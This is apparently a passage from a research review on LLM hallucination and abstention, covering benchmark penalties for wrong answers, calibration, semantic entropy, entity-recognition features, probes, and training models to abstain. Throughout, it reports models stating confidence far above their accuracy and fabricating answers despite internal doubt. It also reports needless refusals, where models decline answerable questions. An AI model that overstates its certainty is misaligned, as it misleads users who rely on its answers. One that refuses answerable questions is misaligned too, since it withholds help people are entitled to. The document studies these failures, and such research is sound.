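The clearest case of adoption is AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of obscure facts. It appeared about two months after the preprint, and Jackson and colleagues cite the preprint's argument as a reason to penalise wrong guesses.

Artificial Analysis added hallucination to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues had asked for. In version 4, according to VentureBeat, accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% and the hallucination rate 5%.

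These weights are large enough to change the best strategy. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and would get a fifth of the rest right by guessing. Guessing raises its accuracy from 50% to 60% but also raises its conditional hallucination rate from 0% to 100%. Under the version 5.0.1 weights, the model gets 6 index points from this test if it guesses and 10 if it abstains.

However, the formula can lower a model's score when the model learns more answers, because the conditional rate divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong. If it learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, on which it now abstains, its conditional rate would rise from 57% to 60%. It would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, so its score would fall slightly. Simply deducting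 points for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

Elsewhere in the index, declining to answer still mostly earns nothing. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of HLE with a weight of 10%, counts only right answers. Artificial Analysis also runs a separate legal test that gives no credit for work containing a serious hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. A model that declines the task also gets zero, so declining scores no better than hallucinating.

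Anthropic reports a net score, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, so the additional wrong answers must have roughly matched the additional right ones. The two versions are nearly tied with a penalty of 1, but Mythos 5.1 would score worse than Mythos 5 with a penalty of 3.

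The website Live in the Future points out that OpenAI's researchers wrote most of the *Nature* paper, yet the company released GPT-5.5, which has a conditional hallucination rate of 86%, two days after the paper came out.

At some other companies, the rates have fallen sharply. When the test was new, The Decoder reported conditional rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for xAI's Grok 4. Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 at 17% by the spring of 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon at 4% by December. One would expect such drops if developers had responded to the new scoring. But OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same leaderboard and still have rates of 50% or more, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Nobody outside Google knows what it changed or why.

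A light penalty may change little. One scheme in *Check The Scoreboard* deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n options. The resulting ranking of the models was close to the ranking by ordinary accuracy, and the GPT-5 models rarely abstained. With four options the penalty is 1/3, and the threshold formula gives 25%, which is the chance of guessing correctly at random. A model that can do even slightly better than chance should therefore answer, so the GPT-5 models may have been right to abstain rarely.

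### When a model misjudges its chances

The threshold rule works only if a model's estimate of p is roughly right. Suppose a model estimates that it is 95% likely to be right but is right 60% of the time. At a penalty of 9, it will answer and lose an average of 3 points per question (0.6 − 9 × 0.4).

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that many models neither estimate their chances of being right well nor act on their estimates. They gave models questions from three benchmarks, including HLE, and stated a penalty of up to 100 for wrong answers. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

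The researchers then applied the threshold rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence, instead of leaving the decision to the models. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often detect their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

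That is only part of the problem, because all ten models still scored below zero and would have done better by always abstaining. Their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. Better scoring would give developers a reason to train models to abstain when their confidence is low and to make their confidence estimates more accurate, but it can't by itself make an overconfident model less confident.

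These results seem to conflict with the SimpleQA experiment, in which models did respond to the stated rule. GPT-5-mini was tested in both studies, and on SimpleQA it went from abstaining on most questions to answering nearly all of them. The kind of question may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. SimpleQA questions require recalling a single fact, whereas many HLE questions require long reasoning, and a model may be more confident in an answer it reached by reasoning.

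SimpleQA also covers only one kind of unfamiliar input, rare facts. A programmer who asks for help with "dotenv-vault-lite" hasn't asked whether the package exists, and a model that assumes it does has no reason to abstain, however large the penalty. The two-answer filter might not help either, since both answers could easily agree. Penalties could still help if benchmarks included such requests. The mixture of impossible and solvable programming requests from Dasu and colleagues would be a reasonable start.

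## Whether a model can tell that it is outside its knowledge

Penalties for wrong answers can teach a model when to abstain only if some signal distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. The view that hallucination results from incentives assumes that this signal exists and that better scoring can train models to use it. The view that models depend on familiar patterns suggests that, if they learn to recognise their own ignorance from examples, the signal would fail on inputs unlike those examples, where users need it most. The problem would be fundamental if the signal were missing, but not if models merely ignored it.

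Researchers usually score such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model could score 1 while never giving any answer more than 5% confidence. A rule of answering only above 75% confidence would then stop it from answering at all.

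### The model's own estimate

The simplest signal is the probability that a model gives to its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against choosing it. The models were better at comparing the listed answers than at recognising that all of them were wrong, which is closer to what abstention requires.

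For open questions, the researchers tried two other estimates. For the first, P(True), they had the model write an answer and then asked it whether the answer was true or false. Without worked examples in the prompt, the estimate was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated. It improved with 20 examples, and again when the model first saw several of its own answers to the same question.

The second estimate, P(IK), for "I know", comes before the model has written any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were right, and trained the model to predict that share from the question alone. They then tested it on other tasks:

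| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The signal carries over to new tasks, but much of it is lost. On arithmetic, the estimates ranked the questions well but were often far from the real success rates, so the result is less useful than it looks. Their mean squared error was 0.19, compared with 0.04 when training included arithmetic. On story completion, the model gave low estimates to everything.

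Most of the errors on new tasks were underestimates, which would lead to needless refusals rather than fabrication. But after the broader training, the model became overconfident on school mathematics, so a developer can't correct for distribution shift by assuming that estimates on new tasks are always too low.

P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, may partly reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so some of the signal is self-knowledge, but the difference was small. A general sense of difficulty would be little help when a question looks easy but concerns something the model never encountered.

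Asking a model whether it knows the answer is even less reliable, as GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence of 91% on very hard questions suggests. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but responded that it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model responded that it didn't know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. These are individual cases, but they show that a model's report of its knowledge can contradict its performance in either direction.

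### Disagreement between answers

One can ask a model the same question several times instead of asking how sure it is. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) targets confabulations, its term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

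Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probability of each group, P(c), and compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

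SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

A simpler version, for models that don't reveal their probabilities, uses the share of answers in each group. Suppose ten answers to a question about somebody's birthday fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats, the maximum, and ten identical dates would give 0. The two-answer filter of Kalai and colleagues is similar to this method but needs less computation, and it would let this birthday question through 30% of the time.

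The method's weakness is that ten identical wrong answers also get a score of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't address errors that a model makes consistently, and Tan and colleagues later found that it did no better than chance on them.

Semantic entropy detects other errors fairly well. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, it averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a difference in the answer. The results varied little across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Still, an AUROC of 0.79 means that when a wrong answer is paired at random with a right one, the wrong answer looks at least as trustworthy about one time in five.

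Semantic entropy has an important advantage under distribution shift because it needs no labelled examples and so has no training distribution of its own. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, and it averaged 0.687.

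But these tests covered only some kinds of unfamiliar input. The questions came from trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics, and one dataset was a version that leaves out deliberately unanswerable questions. Like the two-answer filter, semantic entropy could miss an invented package such as "dotenv-vault-lite", because all ten answers might agree.

Grouping by meaning also requires judgement. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question.

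Long answers need an extra stage because two accurate biographies may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people, extracted 150 claims, turned each claim into questions, and sampled new answers to those questions. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it requires many more model calls than writing the biography.

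### Names that seem familiar

A model's internal activity can also contain a signal that it lacks knowledge, even when its answer doesn't reflect this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal using sparse autoencoders. These tools break a network's activity into many features, each of which is inactive most of the time and often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

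"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Google's small Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got everything wrong, and it dropped the cases in between. It then searched for features in the models that were active for one group and inactive for the other across all four types of subject.

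They found such features, most clearly in the middle layers. The "known" feature was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature for "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men". So even a model with 2 billion parameters has some internal record of whether it recognises a name, including names that differ from famous ones by a single word.

These features also affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 test questions, and blocking that feature sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

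The features found in the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to create the signal, and post-training seems to connect it to refusal. This supports the view that a chat model need not keep the base model's errors on rare facts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it had no definitive record of him.

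In the assistant setting, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, strengthens them. A name like Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport for him, sometimes chess.

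This mechanism can fail when a subject is only partly familiar. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name weakly activated some of the "known" features, which suppressed the default refusal, and the model gave a plausible guess from his field instead. Strongly inhibiting the "known" features eventually made the model refuse. It also refused without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

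So the signal seems to track whether a name is familiar, not whether the model knows the fact in question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as a misfire that can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. If so, models should fabricate most often about subjects that are neither famous nor completely unknown. Ferrando and colleagues dropped most such subjects from their dataset, so the clean separation they found probably overstates how well the signal works on ordinary questions.

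The same mechanism might explain why the models Dasu and colleagues tested fabricated much more for plausible package names than for misspelled ones. "Dotenv" and "vault" are both familiar in programming, so their combination may seem familiar too. But nobody has traced the mechanism in those models.

A model can also recognize an entity and still hold a false belief about it. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* found entity features that work in several languages, but when prompted in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering with these features also worked on this false belief.

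Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that may be more useful for half-familiar subjects. Among questions that a Gemma chat model chose to answer, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on statements that, for example, the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model therefore has some information about its likely errors even after it decides to answer.

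The account of Claude is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tools give satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

### Detectors away from their training data

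Many researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers that pass between its layers) to predict whether a statement is false. A probe can be very accurate on data like its training examples. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used one of the simplest kinds of probe and got an average AUROC of 0.952 across three models and three datasets. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports at least 0.997 on one set of questions.

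Lee and colleagues also trace most of the signal for each dataset to one direction in the space of hidden states, which is the difference between the average hidden state for factual examples and the average for hallucinated ones. Removing that direction reduces detection to chance. The directions for different datasets are at right angles to one another, so a score along one gives no information about a score along another. This may be why earlier researchers found that such detectors fail on new datasets.

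The three datasets contain different things that researchers call hallucination, from popular misconceptions to replies that conflict with a supplied document, and there is no obvious reason why these should leave the same trace. The results therefore may not mean that models have no general sense of falsehood. The experiments also used prepared pairs of factual and hallucinated examples, so a high score doesn't show that a model can detect its own mistakes as it makes them.

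Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ruled out the simpler explanation that the probes fail but the underlying signal survives. They altered true and false statements with typos, negations, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered statements. If the model still separated true from false statements internally, the new probes should have found the difference.

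For Llama 3.1 8B, probes began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but the score fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. Other models and datasets showed the same decline, which occurred even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. They checked this measure against the public training data of the OLMo model, where it closely matched how often similar phrases appeared.

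This is the best evidence here for the pattern view, because it shows that the signal itself weakens. But some of the decline may come from errors in the altered statements. Automatic translation and negation introduce errors, and enough typos can remove the detail that makes a statement true or false, so a human reader would do worse on such statements too.

*CrossHallu* tests whether a detector trained in one setting works in another. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, collected answers from six open models to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. They added HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. The detector used the model's hidden states, attention and token probabilities. These are the average AUROCs across the six models, calculated from the published scores:

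| Detector trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Detector performance fell more when the language changed than when the questions changed. On the same questions in Arabic, a detector trained on English scored about half as far above chance (0.5) as one trained on Arabic. A detector trained on Arabic lost over 60% of that margin on English, compared with one trained on English.

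Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, the English detector scored 0.43 on Arabic answers, so reversing its verdicts would have worked better. For Phi-4-mini it scored 0.78, as good as a detector trained on Arabic. The Phi-4-mini result, from Alansari and colleagues' own table, contradicts their statement that a change of language lowers performance in every model. They suggest that transfer works better when a model represents the two languages similarly.

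Two details make these results less certain. Nearly all the answers to HalluScore were wrong. Phi-4-mini's scores appear to imply that 197 of its 206 answers were wrong, so its AUROC there would depend on only nine correct answers. Also, when the language changed, the researchers rescaled the measurements using the whole test set, which let the detector adjust to a batch of unlabelled answers in the new language. A chatbot answering its first question in that language would not have such a batch.

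Results from October 2026 are more encouraging. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the hidden states of a second model that reads the answer. It scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on a question-answering dataset outside its training data, though it did less well on dialogue and summaries. However, its cut-off for calling an answer hallucinated was less accurate on new data, a problem Kadavath and colleagues also had with their estimates. Products need a cut-off to choose which answers to show, so a bad one causes too many refusals or too many fabrications even when the detector ranks answers well. The detector also works without access to the first model's internals, which suggests that such probes need not measure self-knowledge. They may instead compare the answer with the rest of the second model's input.

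Another approach treats a hallucination as a kind of out-of-distribution input. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts methods for spotting images or texts from categories that a classifier never saw in training. On TruthfulQA, the adapted methods were competitive with others that need only a single answer. But unfamiliarity and error don't always occur together, as the new proofs and the car-wash question showed.

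### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that training a hallucination detector only on true text usually can't work, even with an enormous collection of text and unlimited time and computing power.

One adaptation of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game models hallucination detection. The opponent secretly chooses K, a set of true statements, from a list of candidate sets, and G is the set of all statements the language model would output. The detector can check whether any particular statement is in G. After each new example from K, it must guess whether G contains anything outside K, and it succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on. Such a detector provably exists for a list of candidates if and only if an algorithm could identify K itself for that list,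 which is possible for few lists.

For example, suppose a street has either a finite number of houses, numbered from 1, or infinitely many, and a language model generates the claim that there is a house at every number. The opponent keeps revealing house 1. Since the street might have only one house, the detector must eventually flag the claim as a hallucination. The opponent then reveals house 2 and repeats the first two houses until the detector flags the claim again, and then reveals house 3. If the opponent continues this way forever, every house is revealed, so the street is endless and the claim is true, but the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times.

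Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. They seem to be mistaken in saying that no detector works for it. A detector could compute the greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far, which eventually identifies the right candidate, and check whether the model's outputs are multiples of that divisor. The proof of the theorem doesn't depend on the example.

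The result changes completely when false statements are labelled. If the opponent must mark every possible statement as true or false, the detector only has to check whether the model would produce any statement marked false. This works for every countable list of candidates.

Labels matter because a reader of true text can't distinguish a fictional package from a real one that the text doesn't mention. Someone has to mark "dotenv-vault-lite" as fictional, but such labels are easy to produce.

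The limit is fundamental to learning from true examples alone, whatever the detector's design, but its practical implications are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The detector has to decide whether a model ever hallucinates, and today's chatbots are already known to do so. It also has access only to what the model would say, not to how confident the model is, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful signals from sampling or hidden states. The positive result requires every falsehood to eventually appear with a label, so it doesn't help when a false statement is new.

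### How far the signal holds under each kind of shift

Models have usable information about what they don't know, but it mostly indicates whether names are unfamiliar or answers are unstable, not whether answers are false. How much it helps with an unfamiliar input therefore depends on whether that input contains unfamiliar names or leads to unstable answers.

A model is best at detecting that it is outside its knowledge when the subject is rare. If it has never learned a person's birthday, it tends to give different dates when asked repeatedly, and an obscure name tends to trigger its default refusal to answer. Detection fails mainly on half-familiar subjects, such as a researcher whose name the model recognises but whose papers it can't recall.

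The result for "Turquoise Submarine" shows that a model can detect that a name is invented even when it resembles a real one. None of the studies of names included software packages, where fabrication is most persistent. Checking whether several sampled answers agree is a poor way to detect invented names, because the false name in the request can make all the answers agree.

Questions about events after the training cutoff may involve new names or new facts about familiar ones. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 song titles released after their models' cutoff, and the "unknown" features were active more often, as they should be. But the models can't distinguish a new song from an invented one, so the signal justifies saying "I don't recognise this" but not "this doesn't exist". The models in *HALLMARK* that called genuine recent papers fake made this mistake. New facts about familiar names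 are harder to flag. A model that still places Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain recognises both names and may well give the same answer ten times, so neither the "unknown" features nor a check for inconsistent answers would reveal the error.

When an input is missing, the question may contain nothing unfamiliar. Sampling several answers could still help, since Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses when Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked it about the same non-existent medical image. P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when Kadavath and colleagues added a relevant document to the prompt, which is some evidence that such estimates can respond to what the prompt contains. Current models evidently don't use this information reliably, or they would ask for the missing image.

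Unusual wording and new languages weaken the internal signal much more in some models than in others. A developer could measure how much it weakens in each language before relying on a detector in that language.

The evidence is most limited for longer or newly combined tasks. P(IK) trained on trivia was only a little better than chance on school mathematics, and most later studies used short questions or passages. In a long task, a model would also have to detect when it moves outside its knowledge, which a single estimate at the start can't show.

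## Whether learned abstention carries over to new kinds of input

Developers can train a model to decline particular questions, but users will ask questions unlike any in the training set. The training is much less useful if the model goes back to guessing on those.

Explanations of hallucination differ on whether learned abstention should carry over to new kinds of question. If models guess because they are rewarded for guessing, rewarding abstention on some kinds should make them abstain on others too. If they depend on patterns close to their training data, they should learn to abstain only on the kinds they trained on, and hallucination would be fundamental to the present way of learning from examples. The computability and statistical arguments imply little about whether abstention carries over.

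A fair test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions of the new kind, because a model that has learned to decline almost any question will do very well on the unanswerable ones. Some published results could be explained this way.

### Learning to answer anyway

Post-training can also make fabrication worse. A common conjecture is that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer even when it lacks the knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times and counted the fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

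The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more test questions it got wrong. The researchers fitted a linear formula to its test accuracy, in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

If half of the training set is unknown facts and the model fits everything, its accuracy is 36.4%. If it fits only the known half, its accuracy is nearly 41%. The model fits the known facts first, so stopping training early avoids most of the harm. On seven types of fact that were absent from training, the coefficient for the share of the training set made up of fitted unknown facts was −3.0, so the harm was a little over a third as large as on the types seen in training.

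Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how a fine-tuned model responds to questions it can't answer. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), it imitates the responses paired with unknown questions in fine-tuning. A model trained on confident factual answers to those questions will therefore make up a confident answer, while one trained to answer them all with "I don't know" should presumably abstain, even on other subjects, provided it can recognise that a question is unknown.

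*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a habit of answering isn't the main cause of the damage. The team repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. The team also fine-tuned models on invented facts, some about plausible names such as "Bergadena" and some about random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". The names caused more errors as their number grew, while the codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. A habit of answering should have developed equally in both cases.

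Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. When they added a penalty for drifting from an earlier version's outputs, the loss of previously known facts shrank from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. This is convincing for facts the model used to get right, but the study measured only those. It doesn't show what happens with questions the model could never answer, where a habit of answering would matter most.

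### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can also make models refuse less often. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. All four then refused fewer unanswerable questions. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The tendency to answer carried over to a new subject, since refusals also fell on factual questions even though the training was entirely mathematical.

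Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. In one, the model has to find which number somebody erased from a list of consecutive numbers. It is given the average of the remaining numbers but not where the list starts. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems and 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 1% in both cases. Its accuracy on answerable math problems fell by at most 2 points on four tests and by 8 points on a fifth, which has only 40 questions.

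The jump from 1% to 94% is weaker evidence that abstention carries over than it appears, because all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except mathematics would have refused all of the factual questions, and the study included no answerable factual questions that could reveal this.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested many more reasons for abstaining, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern recent events, and some leave out a necessary detail, as when a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without stating its weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics, the subject they had trained on. Their written reasoning often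 expressed doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

The most useful results on transfer come from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but worsened it on questions whose context lacked a key detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. If so, abstention learned on other kinds of question did not carry over to these, as the pattern view predicts. The final stage, reinforcement learning for correct answers, then reduced abstention.

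However, a system message that described when to abstain increased abstention without causing many more needless refusals. So the models could recognise more of these questions than they declined by default, which fits the view that they lacked an incentive to abstain. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so I don't expect the 24% figure to hold for current ones.

### A reward for honest confidence

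Instead of rewarding refusals, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

R = A − (q − A)²

where A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% scores 0.09 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.27. The model also can't gain by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong, since that scores at most 0.

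A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. An honest answer with 30% confidence would lose 0.31 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing.

Because p² is above zero whenever the model has any chance of being right, this reward trains the model to state its confidence accurately, not to abstain. A developer who wants abstention still has to add a confidence threshold, so reliable abstention on new questions depends on whether stated confidence remains accurate for them.

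Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B either on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions from which they had removed some of the supporting paragraphs, or on mathematics. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Reward | Gap on the same kind of question | Gap on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 37 | 46 |
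| HotpotQA | Honest confidence | 3 | 21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 26 | 49 |
| Mathematics | Honest confidence | 10 | 25 |

Calibration carried over in part to unfamiliar datasets. The new reward roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on them, with little effect on accuracy itself. But after training on HotpotQA, the gap was still seven times as large on unfamiliar datasets as on HotpotQA. A stated confidence of 75% on a new kind of question could easily mean a 54% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high, and that the model may still be very confident in several answers that contradict one another.

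A short round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning on mathematics further reduced the gap on other datasets, to 18 points. But accuracy on those datasets fell to 44%, below the untrained model's 48%.

### Paying a model to abstain

Training can also reward abstention directly. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above c. Standard reinforcement learning worked badly with this reward. With c at 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training problem. While a model is weak, abstaining gets a higher average reward than answering, so training makes the model abstain more. Once it abstains nearly every time, it produces almost no right answers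 to learn from.

Their method instead maximises

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

where p_S is the probability of a right answer and p_E of a wrong one. Because log p_S falls without limit as p_S approaches zero, training pushes back strongly against complete silence. In return, the model keeps guessing a little. If c is 0.8 and the model would solve a problem in 20% of attempts, the formula is highest when it attempts the problem a quarter of the time. The plain reward would be highest if it never tried.

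On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while its right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model used its own successes and failures to learn when to abstain, whereas the models of Shi and colleagues were given problems labelled as unanswerable.

The researchers then ran the model, trained only on mathematics, on AbstentionBench. They report its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. The score rose from 0.472 at a bold setting to 0.677 at the most cautious, compared with 0.590 for the developer's own assistant model of that size. Arora and colleagues call these results "hints of generalization", which seems about right. A program that always abstained would score 0.667 on a dataset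 where half the questions are unanswerable. The cautious setting also adds an instruction to avoid guessing, and Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that instructions alone can increase abstention.

Another study found almost the opposite. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen models on questions about dates and periods, some of which the accompanying passage could not answer. They then tested the models on SQuAD, which has questions about other passages, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

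| Model and training | SQuAD: correct abstentions, out of 1,531 | SQuAD: needless abstentions | MMLU: correct abstentions, out of about 240 | MMLU: needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, no added training | 1,266 | 1,047 | 18 | 103 |
| 1.5 billion, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 billion, no added training | 193 | 19 | 17 | 60 |
| 7 billion, training on example answers | 1,062 | 330 | 42 | 92 |

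The table's reinforcement learning results come from a model trained on the easier of two sets of questions about time. Its abstention improved on that set, but it almost stopped abstaining on SQuAD. Its original abstentions were not very reliable, though, since 45% of them were unnecessary.

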